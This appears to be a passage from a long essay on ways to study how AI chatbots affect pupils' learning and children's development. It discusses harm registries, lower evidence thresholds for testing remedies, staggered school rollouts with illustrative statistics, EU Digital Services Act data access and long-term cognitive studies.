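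AI companies now face lawsuits both over their leaders' support for a slowdown and over continued development. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, their case relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on the leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Neither case depends on how chatbots affect pupils' learning or people's friendships.

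A general slowdown would do little to protect pupils directly, because the chatbots they already use can write their essays. But it could help researchers. If companies replaced their main models every two years instead of every few months, a school could run a year-long trial of the chatbot its pupils used at home, and teachers could read the results while that chatbot was still available.

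## Can evidence be produced faster?

Companies are unlikely to slow their releases to let researchers catch up, so some researchers want to speed up the research. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, Orben and Matias propose registries where the public can report harms, and panels that quickly judge early evidence. They would also require less proof when companies withhold data, and have scientists test remedies while still studying the harm.

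### Registries of harm

A harm registry would work much like the schemes for reporting polluted rivers or car crashes. A mother who thinks a companion chatbot has made her son withdrawn could report it, staff would group her report with similar ones, and researchers would investigate the groups that looked most serious. Officials could also add information about AI to records they already keep, such as those on deaths and domestic violence.

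*Bad If True*, from the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, describes a list of harms that would be serious if real. Listing a harm wouldn't mean that anyone had confirmed it. Harms would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in, and scientists could cite the list when they applied for funding. This might bring grants sooner, since funders have tended to wait until a worry is widespread. Consumer Reports adds that laboratory tests and population surveys can miss harm to small groups when a product treats each user differently, as chatbots do.

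A registry counts reports but not users, which makes the reports hard to interpret. Reports from 300 parents that a chatbot has made their children withdrawn would be alarming if 1,000 children used it, but could be a coincidence if three million did, because many children become withdrawn without any chatbot. A news story could also double the number of reports in a week even if the harm stayed the same.

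*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI, and gives an idea of what a registry for children might contain. The data cover what happened and how, but include little about who was harmed and don't link repeated incidents over time. Ten similar incidents might therefore involve ten children or one child ten times, which matters a great deal for an effect that builds up. Linking incidents would help, but registries will always be better at catching a chatbot that encourages self-harm than a gradual loss of skill that nobody notices.

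### Less proof before testing a remedy

Scientists and designers often have to show that a product causes harm before they can test ways of reducing that harm. Orben and Matias's "minimum viable evidence" would lower that requirement. In Nature's *The fight to keep big tech in check*, Orben explains that it would apply when a product lacks adequate safety information and nobody can produce it quickly. Researchers would need even less evidence to begin testing if the company obstructed independent studies and did not disclose its own safety tests. A company could raise the standard of proof by opening its records.

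For example, teachers might report that pupils who use a certain homework chatbot can't plan an essay without it. A panel asks the company for usage records, and the company refuses. The panel decides that the teachers' reports and a few small experiments are enough to justify testing a remedy, such as a version that asks for the pupil's own plan before drafting. Some classes, chosen by lot, get the new version. If their pupils go on to write better alone than pupils in the other classes, the school has a useful remedy and some evidence that the original version was holding pupils back.

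Orben already co-leads a study of this kind, a trial of reducing social media use in Bradford, in northern England, according to the Science Media Centre (2026). Yet she has told an audience of worried parents that the evidence doesn't show social media to be the main cause of worsening mental health among children. Her doubt is consistent with running the trial, because testing a remedy requires only a reasonable suspicion of harm.

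The panels, which Orben and Matias call "science courts", could consist of members of the public, people from affected communities, or experts. Their verdicts might depend heavily on the question they were asked. In the conflicting American reports that Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared, for example, the Surgeon General's office found too little evidence that social media was safe for young people, while the National Academies found too little evidence that it harmed them as a population. Both findings can be right, so a science court would have to settle in advance whether it was looking for proof of safety or proof of harm. It would also have to work fast, which would limit how thoroughly it could review the research. The Surgeon General's report ran to 25 pages, whereas the National Academies' systematic review took 287.

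### Would this produce too many false alarms?

One objection to lowering standards of proof is that it leads to false alarms and then to bad policy. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski warn that policies based on overstated evidence can do unintended harm and reduce public trust in scientists.

A looser standard of evidence could produce many more false alarms, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people suspect AI products of 100 harms, of which 10 are real. A strict standard flags five of the real harms and four of the imaginary ones. A looser standard flags nine of the real harms but also 27 imaginary ones, so three quarters of its alarms are false.

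The reply is that a flag only leads to more research and perhaps a small trial. Consumer Reports says scientists would keep appropriately high standards for questions that need a conclusive answer, and that pooling evidence on a list would discourage people from rushing to conclusions after a single study. The philosophical idea behind this is the argument from inductive risk, which holds that scientists should consider the social consequences of each kind of mistake when they decide how much evidence to require (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025, *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*).

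A simple version of this can be written as a formula. Let *B* be what a measure gains if the harm is real, and *C* what it costs if the harm is imaginary. The measure is worth taking when the probability of harm is greater than

*C* / (*B* + *C*).

If *B* is 9 and the downside of a trial in a few classrooms is 1, the trial is worthwhile at any probability above 10%. A national ban with the same *B* but a downside of 21 needs a probability above 70%. Evidence that is far too weak to justify a ban can therefore be enough to start testing remedies.

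I find this reply convincing in principle, but politicians and journalists may ignore the distinction. The Brookings premortem was meant to identify risks early, yet the Chicago parents' pledge cites it in support of a moratorium. A registry could reduce this problem by stating the basis for each entry and removing entries that are still unsupported after a fixed time.

### Rapid tests in schools

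Schools need a way to judge products that change faster than researchers can run large trials. Stacey Alicea, who directs a research partnership on teacher training, and Meghan McCormick, who oversees research at a foundation, propose "implementation R&D" in *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up* (2026). They write that only one in five educational technology products in classrooms has any evidence of improving teaching or learning.

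One method builds evidence in stages. Researchers first check whether a few schools can use the tool. Next they test whether it changes the behaviour it targets, such as how a teacher responds to a pupil's mistake. If it doesn't, the developers revise it before anyone spends money on measuring test scores. A large randomised trial follows once the tool is stable, schools use it consistently, and early results are promising.

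In the early stages, researchers can use A/B tests, which give different users different versions of one feature. For example, the education organisation Teaching Lab has an AI tool that coaches teachers. An ongoing study compares the standard version with one that emphasises student-centred teaching. The tool records teachers' responses as they happen, so researchers don't have to sit in classrooms and code what they see by hand. They can therefore run several rounds of testing in the time older methods needed for one.

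These tests are useful for improving a product but can miss most of the effects that worry critics of fast deployment. If both versions weaken pupils' writing equally, comparing them will show no difference, however many pupils take part. Slow effects are also very hard to detect in a short test. Suppose one version lowers pupils' writing skill by 0.01 standard deviations a month compared with the other. A one-month test would need 160,000 pupils in each group to detect the loss reliably, according to the earlier formula for sample sizes. If the loss kept growing at that rate, a two-year test would need fewer than 300 in each group.

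Frequent testing also produces flukes. A company that runs 100 comparisons between equally good versions will find about five "significant" differences at the usual 5% level.

Alicea and McCormick say their method doesn't replace large trials. But a chatbot may never become stable enough to reach the last stage. School systems could avoid this problem by testing a rule for using AI, such as "hints before answers", that can stay the same when the model changes.

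### Introducing a tool in random order

Districts often introduce a new tool a few schools at a time because they can't train every teacher at once. If a lottery sets the order, the schools still waiting can serve as a fair comparison group, and every school gets the tool in the end. Li and colleagues' university trial used a simple version of this design.

In a hypothetical rollout, ten schools adopt an AI writing tool over five terms, two starting each term. Each term of use in this example lowers pupils' unaided writing scores by 0.05 standard deviations, until the loss levels off at 0.20 after four terms.

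| End of term | Schools using the tool | Schools waiting | Loss in the first two schools | Loss in the last two schools | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

For the first four terms, the gap equals the true loss. It starts to shrink in the fifth, when the last two schools begin using the tool. By the end of the eighth term, pupils in all ten schools write worse than they would have without the tool. But the schools no longer differ, so a researcher who started comparing them then would find no sign of harm.

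If the loss never levelled off, the gap between the first and last schools would stay at 0.20 while the loss kept growing, because the first schools would always be four terms ahead. A harm that appeared only after six terms of use would show up in the first schools before the others, but researchers would see it only if they kept testing after the rollout finished. A change that reached every school at once, such as employers coming to expect less of school-leavers' writing, would never show up in the comparison.

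*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* points out that trials of individuals miss what happens when a whole class changes its habits. A rollout by school captures this, but not changes in the wider culture.

Ten schools are also too few for a precise answer. If schools' average scores vary by 0.15 standard deviations for unrelated reasons, comparing two schools with eight gives a standard error of

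0.15 × √(1/2 + 1/8) ≈ 0.12.

The loss would have to be about 0.33 for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing each school with its own earlier results would help, but a real rollout would probably need dozens of schools. The district should also agree beforehand to stop if early results are bad. Otherwise, if the tool is harmful, the lottery would only determine who gets it first.

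### Legal rights to companies' data

A rollout shows what happens with a school's own tool, but most homework help comes from chatbots whose records belong to private companies. European law may soon open some of those records. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The law's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce risks including harm to minors and to users' mental well-being.

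The designation also gives researchers rights to data. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two routes. Independent researchers, including those at nonprofits, can obtain data that is publicly accessible on the service. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request private data to study risks to society or check what the company is doing about them. The first route is of little use for studying homework, because a pupil's conversation with ChatGPT isn't public.

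Nobody yet knows whether the second route reaches those conversations either. ChatGPT qualified for the designation through its search function, which OpenAI reported had 159.1 million users in the EU. But a pupil who asks for an essay on *Macbeth* may not trigger a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, though they note that the EU designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging. *Between search and platform* (2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, and that OpenAI should have to deal with the risks of both.

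The law's record with social media suggests that access will be slow in any case. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for data from TikTok on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. Two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The application was rejected on 19 February 2026 on the grounds that the team had failed five of the seven criteria, including proof of its independence from commercial interests. By 19 May, national regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission (2026).

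*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, said in a September talk that regulators had not yet approved any request for private data. This conflicts with Vermeulen and Lemoine, who had written two weeks earlier that the group AlgorithmWatch was already using this route to investigate Google's AI search summaries. Applicants must meet formal security standards and apply separately for each platform. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) notes that they must also show that the data they want are necessary, but may not know enough about what a company holds to say exactly what they need.

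Britain is considering other ways to give researchers social media data. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) sets out the proposals of a taskforce whose report Boutopoulou led. Researchers would get clearer legal protection for collecting public posts automatically, users could donate their own data, and an independent body would eventually handle data that only companies hold. A 2025 law already lets the government create a system for researchers' access, but nobody has settled how the independent body would be run or paid for.

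Data donation seems the most promising of these methods for chatbots, because a pupil and her parents could agree to share her chat history without waiting for a regulator to decide what counts as search. But volunteers may differ from other users, and few teenagers will share the conversations they find most embarrassing. Researchers could test data donation in schools that take part in a rollout, to link what pupils asked the chatbot to how well they later wrote without it.

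### What companies publish, and whom they let in

For now, outsiders depend largely on what companies choose to release. OpenAI has published figures on what people use ChatGPT for and worked with MIT on the month-long trial of its effects on loneliness. Anthropic publishes reports on how people use Claude. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gives a rough idea of how many users may need help, but it doesn't measure whether ChatGPT made them better or worse.

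In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outsiders much closer access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope.

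None of these evaluators appears to be studying effects on learning or relationships. METR recently estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving and tested how well OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. This work was about models and companies, whereas a study of social effects has to follow users. METR could probably do some of that research, since it has run trials of how AI affects software developers. The agreements also weaken the argument that company records are too sensitive for any outsider to see. A company that can give evaluators access to its research could let a few education researchers analyse anonymised conversations on its premises.

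### Following children for years

Even full access to chat records wouldn't show how a child's thinking develops. Orben wants governments to work with companies to fund long-term research centres, as they do in industries such as food production, because small, short grants can't support studies that last for years.

Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026) uses "cognitive stunting" for the possibility that children who rely on AI too early never fully develop the ability to think for themselves. It compares this with physical growth, which American paediatricians have tracked against standard charts since 1977. A child who is short for her age isn't necessarily ill, but her height gives the doctor a reason to look further. Brookings asks whether a similar warning sign could exist for thinking, and wants Congress to look into how to define, measure and report it.

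Some of the tools already exist. The NIH Toolbox, a set of tests from the US National Institutes of Health, measures cognition from age seven into old age and compares people with others their age. A companion version covers ages three to six. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study follows more than 10,000 young Americans. It began testing them at nine or ten, several years before ChatGPT came out, so it has a baseline for their later results. But they are now in their late teens, and most learned to write paragraphs long before they had access to chatbots.

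Nobody has yet demonstrated the harm that the term "stunting" implies. Brookings relies partly on a survey linking AI use to lower critical thinking scores and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which followed children as they grew up. Thinking is also harder to measure than height. Lack of sleep, poor teaching or illness could lower a child's score too, so researchers would need to record how each child used AI as well as how well she reasoned.

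A chart can also hide a change that affects everyone. Suppose AI lowers all children's reasoning by 0.2 standard deviations, and the publisher updates a test's norms using those same children. The average child would be at the 42nd percentile on the old norms but at the 50th on the new ones, so the decline would disappear from the chart. Detecting such a change requires keeping the old norms and some of the old questions.

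Researchers could shorten the wait by following several age groups at once. If they started with children aged 6, 9 and 12 and followed each group for three years, they could piece together development from 6 to 15 in three years instead of nine. This assumes that today's six-year-olds will grow up much like the nine-year-olds ahead of them. That is doubtful, because children who are twelve in 2026 were eight when ChatGPT came out and could probably already read, while six-year-olds were two.
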